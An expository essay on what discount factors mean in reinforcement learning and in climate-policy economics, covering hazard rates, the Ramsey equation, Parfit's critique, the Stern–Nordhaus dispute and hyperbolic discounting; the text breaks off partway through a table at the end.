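# Temporal discounting as preference, as belief about risk, and as a training device

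## What a discount factor does and three things it can mean

A discount factor is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the factor, so at a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away has 81% of the weight it would have now. Economists use discount factors to compare consumption now with consumption later, and philosophers argue over whether a government may apply them to the welfare of future people. They are also standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The number can stand for quite different things, which are easy to confuse because the formula is the same for all of them.

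### A bus engine and some vocabulary

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a maintenance problem small enough to solve by hand. A manager looks after a bus engine that has either low or high mileage. The mileage is the *state*, the information on which the decision depends. Each period the manager chooses between two *actions*, keeping the engine or replacing it, and then receives a numerical *reward*. Keeping a low-mileage engine yields 1, with an even chance that its mileage will be high next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine yields 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state and guarantees low mileage next period.

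A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "keep at low mileage, replace at high". The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, discounted or not, and the *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the example policy is the best one, and its values are 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high. The high-mileage value follows from the low-mileage value, because a manager with a worn engine pays 0.5 to replace it and has a good one a step later, for a total of 0.9 × 5.34 − 0.5, or 4.31.

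If only the discount factor changes, to 0.5, keeping the worn engine for ever is worth 0.4 and replacing it is worth about 0.23, so the best policy is never to replace it. The best policy switches at a discount factor of roughly 0.61.

Much smaller differences can matter. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three possible first moves, each leading to a steady stream of reward: 2 per step after a short wait, 10 per step after a longer one, or 11 per step after one step more. At a factor of 0.9 the moves are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the stream of 10 is best. At 0.2 the stream of 2 is best. Above 10/11 (about 0.91) the stream of 11 is best, because the higher reward more than makes up for the extra step of waiting.

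*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) cites a 1966 result by Smallwood. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the possible discount factors fall into a finite number of intervals, and within each interval one policy stays optimal. The engine example has two such intervals, which meet at 0.61. The highest interval always reaches up to 1, so once the factor is high enough, raising it further doesn't change the optimal policy.

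### Return, rate and horizon

Write γ (gamma) for the discount factor, R₁ for the next reward, R₂ for the one after it, and so on. The discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

A reward that comes k steps after the next one has the weight γᵏ. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. In between, the weights fall off faster than most people would guess:

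| Steps away | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.37 |
| 500 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.0066 |

At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has to be about 152 times as large as an immediate one to match its value, while at γ = 0.9 no realistic reward at that distance would be large enough.

The *discount rate* is the percentage by which the weight falls per unit of time, so it is 10% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. A high rate means a low factor. Economists usually define the rate as the ρ in γ = 1/(1 + ρ), which gives 11.1% and 1.01%, and the difference hardly matters for low rates. More confusingly, some reinforcement-learning texts, such as Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), call γ itself the discount rate. In those texts an agent with a "high discount rate" is patient, while an economist would take the phrase to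 mean that the agent is impatient.

If a process gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the plain sum is infinite, but the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This number is the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter, though more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it. Dewanto and Gallagher derive a stricter cutoff, the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together add less than a chosen error. If no reward exceeds 1 and the allowed error is 1% of the largest possible return, the cutoff is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99, between four and five effective horizons in both cases.

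### Preference, hazard, training device

Kaelbling and colleagues write that γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep the infinite sum finite. They do not choose among these interpretations, and this report considers slightly broader versions of all three.

The discount factor may represent a preference. Someone with *pure time preference* cares less about a benefit only because it comes later, with its size and probability held fixed. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes this from "time discounting", its broader term for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes. The distinction was needed because Paul Samuelson's 1937 model had combined every motive economists had so far discussed into one discount rate.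 Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise the model's discounted sum, but the single rate caught on. Rawat says economics now treats it as a structural parameter, a primitive fact about what a person wants.

Reinforcement learning also has examples of γ as a preference. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a hypothetical treatment program for type 2 diabetes in which γ depends on the patient's wishes, with more weight on the short term before an important event. This may not be time preference in the strict sense, because the patient wants good blood sugar on a particular day for a particular reason, and a programmer could write that into the reward for that day without changing γ.

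The factor may instead express a belief that the later reward will never arrive. The *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that the process ends or the reward is lost. This reading is old. The Scottish economist John Rae, whom Frederick and colleagues credit with founding the subject in 1834, observed that people in dangerous occupations and unhealthy climates save little: "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals." Rae added that the same people live economically once they move to a healthy part of Europe. If that is right, their taste for the present was never the whole explanation, and part of it was the real chance of not being alive to spend the savings. (Rae also described the pull of immediate pleasure, so both readings are already there, as separate items on one list.)

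The discount factor may also be a *training device*, a setting used to make learning faster or more stable rather than to represent preferences or risk. Many algorithms start with guesses about the value of each state and improve each guess using the guesses for the states that come next. When γ is below 1, applying a round of these updates to any two sets of guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. This property, called a contraction, ensures that exact updates converge to the same answer from any starting point.

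In practice, the choice of γ can be quite mechanical. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up learning with earlier data and policies, computes γ from the length of an episode (one run of a task). It sets the effective horizon to a fifth of that length and limits γ to between 0.95 and 0.995. An episode of 500 steps gets γ = 0.99, so the last reward has a weight below 1% when seen from the start, although the formula doesn't take into account how important the end of the task is.

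*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) shows why a user might accept this. In the paper, a program learns to adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs, with the aim of reducing its running time. In the experiments, larger discount factors tended to give worse running times because learning became less stable, even though a larger γ takes in more of the run and so ought to help. So there can be two discount factors, the *training factor* inside the learning algorithm and the *evaluation factor* that someone uses to judge the result. The evaluation factor is often 1.

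*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, argues that γ should ideally come from the task. Yet lowering γ makes learning with neural networks much steadier, even when the objective includes no discounting. According to the thesis, this blurs the line between a feature of the environment and an adjustable parameter. Dewanto and Gallagher try to separate the two. They call discounting "inherent" when it belongs to the problem, which covers both time preference and hazard, and "artificial" when it belongs to the solution method.

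### Two kinds of uncertainty, two questions

People probably confuse the hazard reading with the training reading because both involve uncertainty. The hazard reading concerns uncertainty about the world. If the bus company may close down, the benefits of a new engine may never arrive, however carefully the manager studies engines. In the training reading, the uncertainty is in the learner's estimates. If the company is safe but the manager has watched only six engines and is unsure whether the chance of wear is really one half, the rewards will arrive, but the manager's estimate of them may be wrong. Data on another thousand engines would fix this.

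A lower γ may be sensible in either situation. With the shaky company, it reflects the true odds of later rewards. With the unfamiliar engine, it keeps the manager from relying on a long calculation based on a poor estimate. Statements about the uncertain future are often ambiguous between these two reasons. Discussing the time value of rewards, Dewanto and Gallagher call it natural to be more certain about the near future because immediate rewards are more likely to result from recent actions. This could describe the world or how well anyone can trace a reward back to its cause.

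Two questions separate the meanings:

1. Would the discount remain if the later reward were certain to arrive?
2. Would it remain if the learner had a perfect model and unlimited data?

| What γ expresses | Remains if the reward is certain? | Remains with a perfect model and unlimited data? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | Yes | Yes |
| Belief about hazard | No | Yes |
| Training device | Yes | No |

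Both questions will come back for every case that follows, from public cost-benefit rules to the training of language models.

A real discount factor can mix these meanings. A person with a time preference of 0.99 per step who also faces a 2% hazard should use 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97, and nobody could recover the two parts from the 0.97 alone. The second question is also awkward to answer when γ is there only to keep an infinite sum finite, because a perfect model does not make the sum finite. In that case it helps to ask whether the exact number matters to the person using it. Someone who needs γ only for the arithmetic can accept any value in the topmost of Smallwood's intervals, where the best policy no longer changes, while someone whose preference really is 0.99 has a reason to insist on that value.

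### Why a constant hazard looks exactly like a discount

Take a process that pays its next reward for certain and after each step survives with probability γ. Once it ends, it pays nothing more. To pay the reward k steps further on, it has to survive k times in a row, and if the steps are independent the chance of that is γ multiplied by itself k times, γᵏ. The expected contribution of that reward is therefore γᵏ times its size. Adding up all the contributions gives

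expected plain total = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

which is the discounted return of the same process without any hazard. (If the rewards are themselves random, their expected values take their place.) An agent that discounts at 0.99 and is sure of the future will thus choose exactly as an agent that does not discount at all but expects the process to end with a probability of 1% at each step.

The identity converts a discount factor into a lifetime. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) equates a factor of 0.95 with a mean lifetime of 19 periods, counting from zero, or 20 rewards. In continuous time, a constant hazard λ corresponds to γ = e^(−λ) (*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, 2019), so γ approaches 1 as λ approaches 0.

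Such translations help check whether a γ explained as a hazard is realistic. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls ordinary discounting a "coarse model" of a finite lifetime, and considers a plant that takes a decision every hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The matching γ is about 0.999998. If γ were the familiar 0.99 instead, reading it as a hazard would imply that the plant breaks down after about 100 hours on average.

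Because of the identity, people can also interpret a γ chosen for another reason as a hazard rate. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) study robots that must reach a target without hitting anything on the way. The equation for this problem is not a contraction, so the usual learning methods are not guaranteed to converge. Hsu and colleagues restore the guarantee with a γ below 1, which they interpret as the probability that the episode continues, though nobody in this setting has estimated a breakdown rate. They prove that the discounted solution never counts a starting position as good if the robot cannot safely reach the target from it, and that the solution comes arbitrarily close to the exact answer as γ approaches 1. They would still want the γ if the episode were certain to continue, so by the first question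 it is not a belief about hazard.

### Where the equivalence breaks

The derivation requires that the hazard be constant and independent of what the agent does, and that the agent care only about the expected total. A hazard that changes over time gives weights other than γᵏ, and an unknown hazard also changes the shape of the discount curve.

If a process gives a reward of 1 per step and has a 1% chance of ending at each step, its expected total is 100, the same as the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 without that hazard. The discounted sum is certain, but the total under the hazard varies from run to run. Half of all runs end with a total of 69 or less, and nearly one in ten ends with 10 or less. An agent that would prefer a guaranteed 90 to this gamble has an attitude to risk that γ cannot express. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues on such grounds that a single number is generally too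 restrictive to represent both time preference and risk preference, and that the formalism should represent them separately.

The assumption that the hazard is independent of the agent's actions probably fails most often in practice, because much of what people and machines do affects how long they last. With the same reward of 1 per step and 1% hazard, the expected total is 1/0.01 = 100. If the agent can give up 10 units of reward once to halve the hazard permanently, the expected total rises to 1/0.005 = 200, or 190 after subtracting the 10. Giving up any amount below 100 would be worthwhile. But an agent whose γ is fixed at 0.99 would decline this trade, because it weights later rewards the same way whether or not the hazard falls. It compares 100 without the trade to 90 with it, and would decline even if it had to give up only 1.

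A fixed discount factor also makes dangerous actions look better than they are, because it ignores any change they make to the hazard. Suppose an action raises the reward from 1 to 1.5 per step but doubles the hazard from 1% to 2%. The true expected total falls from 100 to 75, but an agent that keeps γ at 0.99 calculates 150 and chooses the action.

Dewanto and Gallagher briefly warn that a constant γ may misrepresent a termination that depends on state and action. The fix is to take the hazard out of γ and add a state to the model in which the process has ended and the reward is zero. The probability of entering that state depends on what the agent does. With γ set to 1, the calculation then gives the correct 100 against 190. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly does this by defining a probability of continuing that varies with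 state and action, but it also keeps a constant γ.

If the model includes the 1% hazard and γ stays at 0.99, their effects multiply. The process is now worth about 50 to the agent, and halving the hazard raises that to about 67, so the agent will give up at most 17 units of reward for an improvement that adds 100 to the expected total. Whether this is a mistake depends on where the 0.99 came from. If the agent's owner cares 1% less about rewards for each step of delay, 17 is the right limit. If the 0.99 is left over from when it stood for the hazard, the agent is counting the same danger twice. If somebody chose it to stabilize learning, the low limit is an unintended side effect.

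## The social discount rate and Parfit's argument against it

A flood barrier costs money now and prevents damage for a century or more. To judge whether it is worth building, governments usually apply a *social discount rate*, which lowers the weight of a benefit for each year of delay. At a rate of 5%, economists divide by 1.05 for every year, so preventing £1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about £7,600 today. At 1%, it is worth about £370,000. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether the barrier is judged worth building.

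In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves defines the corresponding discount factor as the most consumption that society should give up today to gain one extra unit at the later date. "Consumption" here includes things without a market price, such as clean air and safety, but it is not the same as welfare, because an extra £100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The discount rate for consumption can therefore differ from the rate for welfare, and people who argue about "the" discount rate sometimes mean different rates.

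### The Ramsey equation

A formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey connects the two rates:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption and δ (delta) is the rate for welfare, which economists usually call the rate of pure time preference. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much welfare from an extra pound, and if η is 2, they get a quarter as much.

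The terms are added together because a unit of consumption moved from this year to the next loses value for two reasons. Welfare next year counts for less, by δ. People will also be richer by then, by g, so the unit will add less to their welfare, by about η times g. With δ at 1%, η at 2 and g at 2%, r is 5%, so a project has to return more than 5% a year to be better than consuming the money now.

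The value of η is partly a moral judgement. Greaves describes a thought experiment in which someone takes money from a person with £50,000 and gives it to a person with £20,000, but loses some of it on the way. Anyone who thinks the transfer is worthwhile as long as no more than 60% of the money is lost should use an η of 1.

The growth term, ηg, adjusts for how much a benefit helps the people who receive it, since the same £100 does less for people who already have more. It would remain even if the later benefit were certain to arrive and the economist had a perfect model. If future people are poorer than we are, g is negative and the term gives more weight to what they receive. The term is therefore not pure time preference, and someone can accept it and still hold that δ should be zero.

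Many philosophers and economists hold that the date of a benefit should not by itself affect its value. Their basic argument is that curing a headache is equally good whatever year it happens in, if everything else about the sufferer is the same. Greaves reports a further argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and it makes no difference to anyone else. The later life seems better, since it is better for her and worse for nobody. A planner with a positive pure rate of time preference (δ) may still rank it lower, purely because of its date.

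### Parfit's argument from probability

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case against the social discount rate in an essay of 1983. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, goes through six arguments for such a rate and rejects them all. One of them is that we should discount remote effects because they are less likely to occur. Parfit thinks this confuses two questions:

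1. Are predictions about the further future less likely to be correct?
2. Suppose that a prediction is correct. May we count the event for less just because it is further away in time?

The answer to question 1 is often yes, but that does not support a yes to question 2, which is in effect whether a discount would remain if the later reward were certain to arrive.

Parfit gives the example of a policy that might let radiation escape. He writes that at a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. That figure is too high. The two dates are 399 years apart, and 1.05 to the power of 399 is about 285 million. Reaching a billion takes about 425 years. (If the weight is instead multiplied by 0.95 each year, the ratio is about 770 million, and reaching a billion takes 404 years.) The error does not affect his argument, since few people would find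 it easier to accept that one death next year outweighs 284 million later ones.

Over four centuries, somebody may invent a defence against radiation or a cure for its effects, so an escape of radiation in 400 years may be less likely to kill people than one next year. A great optimist might even think it a billion times less likely. If that were plausible, we could almost ignore the later escape, because it would be so unlikely to kill anyone. But the optimist is not claiming that the deaths, if they do occur, matter a billion times less. Parfit calls the optimist's discount "probabilistic", and it corresponds to the hazard reading. He calls a discount on the importance of the later deaths themselves "temporal", and it corresponds to pure time preference.

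Predictions about the further future are more often false, so a discount for time roughly matches a discount for improbability. Parfit still objects to using the first in place of the second, for two reasons. A temporal discount misstates our moral view, because it makes us claim that remote deaths are less important when we only believe that they are less likely. He considers it a greater problem that the two discounts do not always agree. The chance that a prediction is true does not fall by a steady percentage each year, and many predictions are more likely to be true of the further future than of the near future.

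Suppose, for example, that engineers build a nuclear waste container that will almost certainly hold for 300 years and almost certainly leak soon afterwards. A 5% annual discount rate gives the most weight to the years in which a leak is least likely, and by year 300 it has divided the weight of any harm by more than two million. Anyone who adopted the rate to account for uncertainty would therefore get the wrong answer by their own standards.

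Parfit treats most of the other arguments in the same way. Each appeals to something that matters morally but correlates only roughly with time. For instance, if a policy will cause genetic deformities, compensating a victim in twenty years costs less now than compensating one next year, because the money can earn interest. This justifies less concern for the later victims only if someone will actually pay them. An analyst who includes this lower cost in a discount rate may keep discounting the deformities even after the plan to pay is abandoned.

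Parfit concludes that these arguments could at most justify a discount rate as a "crude rule of thumb" that would often be wrong. He compares discounting over time with discounting over space. The people to whom we owe most tend to live near us, yet nobody proposes to discount the effects of our acts at n percent per yard.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The dispute became practical when the *Stern Review*, the economist Nicholas Stern's study of the economics of climate change, recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus favoured a "ramp" in which efforts start small and grow. According to Greaves, this difference comes almost entirely from their discount rates. The table shows the inputs she lists for Stern and for Nordhaus's 2008 work, and the resulting weights at 100 years.

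| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | 2% |
| r | 1.4% | 5% |
| Weight of welfare in 100 years | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Weight of consumption in 100 years | 0.25 | 0.0076 |

Preventing a given loss of consumption in 100 years is worth about 33 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Most accounts of the quarrel dwell on pure time preference, but δ explains only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. The other 2.7 come from the growth term, because Nordhaus expects people to get richer faster and attaches more importance to it. With Stern's δ, his rate would still be 4.1%. (Sources differ on the inputs. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, gives Nordhaus's δ as 1.5%, which lowers the weight of welfare in 100 years to 0.23.)

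Stern's δ reflects a belief about risk, not a time preference. He accepts the ethical case for a zero rate, but adds 0.1% a year for the risk that humanity dies out from causes other than climate change. Over a century, this amounts to a nearly 10% chance of extinction. If future people were certain to exist, δ would be zero, so he and Parfit agree about question 2.

Nordhaus's 1% rate cannot plausibly represent a yearly risk of extinction. If that risk were constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Nordhaus does not defend the rate as an extinction risk. He thinks the discount rate should match what people and markets actually do.

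### When the policy changes the risk of extinction

Like the agent that could pay to live longer, a government may be able to change the hazard itself.

Suppose a climate policy lowers the chance of extinction over the next 100 years from 10% to 9%, and that the risk afterwards is 0.1% a year. If humanity survives the century, it can expect to last another 1,000 years on average. With yearly welfare at its present level, the policy adds 1% of those 1,000 years, or ten years of the whole world's welfare, not counting the gain within the century. An analysis that treats extinction only as a fixed discount of 0.1% would leave out this gain. A planner who included the change in risk but also had a pure time preference of 1% would value the ten years at about four months.

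Stern avoids the most obvious overlap by counting only risks unrelated to climate change. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, largely accepts a discount rate for risks that are roughly constant and truly independent of policy, but thinks there are very few. Even the danger from asteroids depends partly on policy, because a richer and more technologically advanced society is better able to deflect them. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are better candidates, but they are so unlikely in any given year that they justify almost no discount. Warming might also raise the risk of extinction indirectly, through disease or war, even if the heat itself is survivable. Such a risk belongs in the model, with a probability that depends on the policy.

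### Discounting for the chance that a policy makes no difference

Even so, there may be a place for a small δ that represents probability. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) defends one by generalizing Stern's approach. On his view, the discount factor for a future year is the probability that the policy still makes its intended difference by then. He counts an event toward the discount only if it lies outside the analyst's model and what happens after it has the same value whichever policy the government chose.

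The conditions let the analyst ignore what such an event is worth. Say that it has happened by a given year with probability p, and that the year then has value U under either policy. Otherwise policy A gives a value of a and policy B a value of b. The expected values are

A: pU + (1−p)a

B: pU + (1−p)b

and the difference between them is (1−p)(a−b). The U has dropped out. The analyst can multiply the difference between the policies by 1−p and never has to say how bad human extinction would be, a question on which ethical theories disagree badly.

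Extinction from non-climate causes meets the conditions if climate policy does not affect its probability. Mintz-Woo argues that the possibility of people leaving Earth and settling elsewhere also meets them, since cutting emissions here would no longer matter to those people. A plague unrelated to the climate may still not meet them, because its death toll depends on population size, which earlier policy may have changed. He tentatively estimates 0.1% for extinction, 0.01% for leaving Earth, and 0.01% for staying but living in some way that climate policy doesn't affect, perhaps under domes, for a total of 0.12%.

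He also gives a range for the extinction part, from 0.05% to 0.42% a year, which he says corresponds to a 5% to 50% chance of extinction by 2100. The 0.42% looks too low. Counting from 2019, a constant hazard of 0.42% a year gives about a 29% chance of extinction by 2100, and a 50% chance would need a hazard of about 0.85%. Someone who thought extinction by 2100 was that likely would have a δ not far below Nordhaus's, even without any pure time preference.

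Mintz-Woo answers the charge that it is wrong to discount people for being distant in time by comparing the discount to the value of a bet. A coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails is worth £5 beforehand, although nobody will ever receive £5. Likewise, discounting a future person's welfare to allow for risk does not imply that the person matters less. Parfit objects that a discount misstates our moral view, and Mintz-Woo replies that δ expresses no moral view and only tells the analyst how to weight costs and benefits. This seems right, provided that everyone remembers what δ stands for. But economists commonly call it the rate of pure time preference even when, as with Stern, it includes no pure time preference, and Mintz-Woo himself finds the name misleading.

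John Broome, a philosopher and economist, would prefer analysts to list the possible outcomes with their probabilities and calculate the expected value explicitly. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal but argues that his shortcut gives the same answer with less work. His argument answers Parfit's greater objection only for events that pass both tests. The shortcut can't be used for something like the waste container, whose danger rises with time and depends on the policy.

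### Partiality towards nearer generations

Mogensen tries to defend something closer to real time preference. The usual argument against it is that a person's place in time cannot lower their moral status. Mogensen replies that caring less about someone need not imply that they have a lower status. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but doesn't think everyone else ought to care more about her too. Philosophers call reasons like his *agent-relative*, because they depend on who is acting. If we may favour our children over our grandchildren, and our grandchildren over later descendants, we may give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before. Stern rejects the other ethical arguments for a positive δ but allowed that this one "has some traction".

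Parfit raised two difficulties for discounting by kinship. First, he thought that special relations make no difference when we inflict grave harms, so a government that expects deaths from nuclear fallout may not move its tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead of citizens. Mogensen finds this hard to believe as a general principle, since most people think it especially terrible to kill one's own parent or child. Second, Parfit argued that a discount for kinship has to level off. We owe some concern to complete strangers and surely no less to our own distant descendants, but a constant discount rate pushes the weight given to those descendants towards zero.

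Mogensen accepts that the rate must fall over time. Economists often object that falling rates make plans inconsistent, so a later government will want to undo what an earlier one decided. But successive generations consist of different people with different loyalties, and he sees no reason why their plans should agree in the way one person's should.

Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would mean valuing one of us above 1,710 descendants. By Mogensen's own principle, this would be acceptable only if we also valued one of us above 1,710 strangers alive today, which he thinks takes clan loyalty too far. For someone who would value one of us above at most ten strangers, a 1.5% rate reaches that limit after about 155 years, after which the discount has to level off.

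Another problem is that kinship covers only one's own descendants. For many people in rich countries, both today's poor and the future poor in developing countries are strangers, so kinship gives them no reason to favour either group. Mogensen's answer is that climate policy may be a decision for present humanity as a whole. Suppose three people are drowning: one child from each of two mothers, and a stranger. The mothers can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither mother has a reason of her own to care whether the second person saved is the other woman's child or the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, everyone now alive might have a shared reason to favour the next generation, who are collectively our children.

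He leaves open who belongs to this group and whether it can act as an agent. If the argument works, the discount survives the test of certainty, because we would care less about later generations even if they were sure to exist. But the discount depends on kinship rather than time, and a planner could give each generation its own weight without using an annual rate.

### How much one generation can owe

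Besides partiality, people resist a zero δ because it could require them to save a lot. Investment grows, so a unit saved today can usually give later people more than we give up, and there may be many of them. Greaves reports a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which, under fairly ordinary assumptions, a zero δ would require people to save over two thirds of their income.

Some economists answer by choosing a higher η, which gives less weight to benefits to richer descendants. Parfit answers that a limit on sacrifice is different from a discount. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, with the same sacrifice either way. The worry about excessive sacrifice then gives us no reason to prevent the minor one instead of the major one, but a discount rate may.

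Tarsney adds a story in which discounting does not even prevent the sacrifice. Satan offers someone bound for a mildly pleasant eternity in Limbo a one-day pass to Heaven, and will double its length for each day they first spend in Hell. However long they have waited, waiting another day seems better, so they never leave. A discount rate of 51% a day solves this, because doubling no longer makes up for the delay, but Satan can bring the problem back by tripling the length instead. He can also offer one day in Heaven now followed by Hell for ever. At that rate, this offer has a slightly positive value and can beat Limbo if Limbo is mild enough. Tarsney would compare undiscounted costs and benefits, decide how much sacrifice morality requires, and then do as much good as that amount allows. Mintz-Woo is less willing to set δ at zero because he thinks an undiscounted far future could make everyone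 now alive a slave to it.

Another worry is mathematical: if the future never ends, undiscounted totals can be infinite and impossible to compare. Partha Dasgupta replies that any positive rate, however small, avoids this problem, and Greaves considers this perhaps the most powerful reply for practical purposes. A rate adopted for this reason could be far below Stern's.

### Rates taken from the market

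Nordhaus objects to choosing δ by ethical argument. He holds that the discount rate on goods is the real return on capital, which one can in principle observe, and cites figures of around 6%. If the true rate r were even 4%, Stern's values for η and g would imply a δ of 2.7%, or his values for δ and g would imply an η of 3.

The strongest argument for Nordhaus's position is that the money could be invested elsewhere. Over a century, £1,000 invested at 5% grows to about £131,500, while the same sum put into a climate project returning 1.4% gives people at that time the equivalent of about £4,000. They would be better off with the first investment if someone actually made it and left them the proceeds. Greaves replies that this compares two investments, whereas the Ramsey equation compares a project with consuming the money now. If society saves too little, a project can be better than consumption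 but worse than the best alternative investment. Market returns also leave out costs to third parties, including those of climate change.

A separate argument appeals to democracy. Martin Weitzman, another economist, accused Stern of paternalism for ignoring the preferences that people show when they save and invest. Parfit had already answered a version of this by distinguishing whether a government should override the majority from whether the majority is right. A majority might want an aggressive war and not care about the innocent people it kills, but that would not show that they are right not to care. Greaves adds that we can learn little about how people may discount the lives of others from how they discount their own future. Their behavior may be a poor guide even for their own future. Tarsney quotes David Hume, who regretted his preference for smaller but nearer goods and wanted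 to be free of it.

### Whether one rate can serve climate policy

Tarsney also doubts the growth term, ηg, which Parfit's probability argument doesn't address. The reasoning behind the term is that losing a given amount of ordinary goods hurts people less when they are richer, but this doesn't apply to many of the losses people fear from climate change. Growing wealth makes a second car less valuable, but not years of life, and it may make people value wilderness more because it can't be manufactured. Some people will also still be poor in the future, so the cost of cutting emissions may fall mostly on rich people today while much of the benefit goes to poor people later.

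Adjusting the discount rate for each case adds nothing to a direct comparison of consumption. Tarsney imagines two future people who each consume half as much as he does, one living 50 years from now and the other 100. With η at 1 and no pure time preference, a unit of consumption is worth twice as much to either of them as it is to him. To express this as an annual discount rate, he needs about −1.4% for the nearer person and −0.7% for the later one. Applying those rates only gives back the factor of two used to calculate them.

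He suggests considering separately a policy's effects on ordinary consumption, environmental goods, disease and displacement among the poor, deaths, and the risk of global catastrophe. Somebody would still have to weigh these against each other, but the moral judgements would be explicit. For small decisions, such as a transport department's choice between two schemes, this may not be worth the effort, and Greaves thinks the standard method suits them well. A global climate policy could change economic growth itself, and there she agrees with Stern that analysts have to compare whole futures directly, which still requires choosing a δ.

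## Unknown hazard rates and hyperbolic discounting

A constant discount rate suits a hazard that is constant and known. People and animals do not seem to discount at a constant rate, and one explanation is that they do not know how large the hazard is.

### Preference reversals

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, many of them prefer the $100. No constant discount factor produces this pattern, because it would discount the one-day delay equally in both cases.

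*Hyperbolic discounting* does produce this reversal of preference. It gives a reward after a delay t the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k at 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $91.67 today, so a person prefers $100 today. When the $100 is 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, they are worth $14.29 and $15.28, so the person prefers the $110. The preference switches when the $100 is five days away. Experimenters have found roughly hyperbolic discount curves in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

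In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz described a slower reversal, in which people put money aside for Christmas early in the year but spend it on a summer holiday. Some guard against this with savings accounts that they cannot easily draw on before December. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, cite an experiment in which pigeons also learned to commit themselves to the patient choice.

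### Averaging over possible hazards

If a stranger offers you $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow, you might well take the million, since the stranger may not come back. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, waiting the extra day seems safer, because a stranger who is still keeping the promise on day 365 is probably reliable. William Fedus and colleagues use this story in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* to introduce an idea from biology. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) observed that the preferences of experimental subjects fit a hazard rate that falls with delay. He attributed the fall to uncertainty about the value of a constant hazard rate.

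If the hazard is λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). An agent that does not know λ has to average this chance over all the values λ might have, weighted by their probabilities p(λ):

S(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ

Sozou used a gamma distribution for p(λ), a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers. With shape a and rate b, its mean is a/b and the average survival is

S(t) = (b/(b+t))ᵃ

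At a = 1, the gamma distribution becomes an exponential one, in which low hazards are the most likely and higher ones steadily less so. If its mean is k, then p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), and

S(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

An exponential prior over hazard rates gives hyperbolic discounting. If *a* rises while the mean stays the same, uncertainty about the hazard shrinks and the discount curve approaches γᵗ, the curve for a known hazard.

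The same thing happens with only two possible hazards. If the hazard is either 1% or 10% per step, with equal probability, and does not change, the expected hazard for the first step is 5.5%. An agent that survives 50 steps has probably been facing the lower hazard, since about 60% of agents survive that long at 1%, compared with about 0.5% at 10%.

| Steps survived | Probability that the hazard is 10% | Expected hazard at the next step | Weight of a reward at this distance, seen from the start | The same weight at a known 5.5% |
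|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 1 | 1 |
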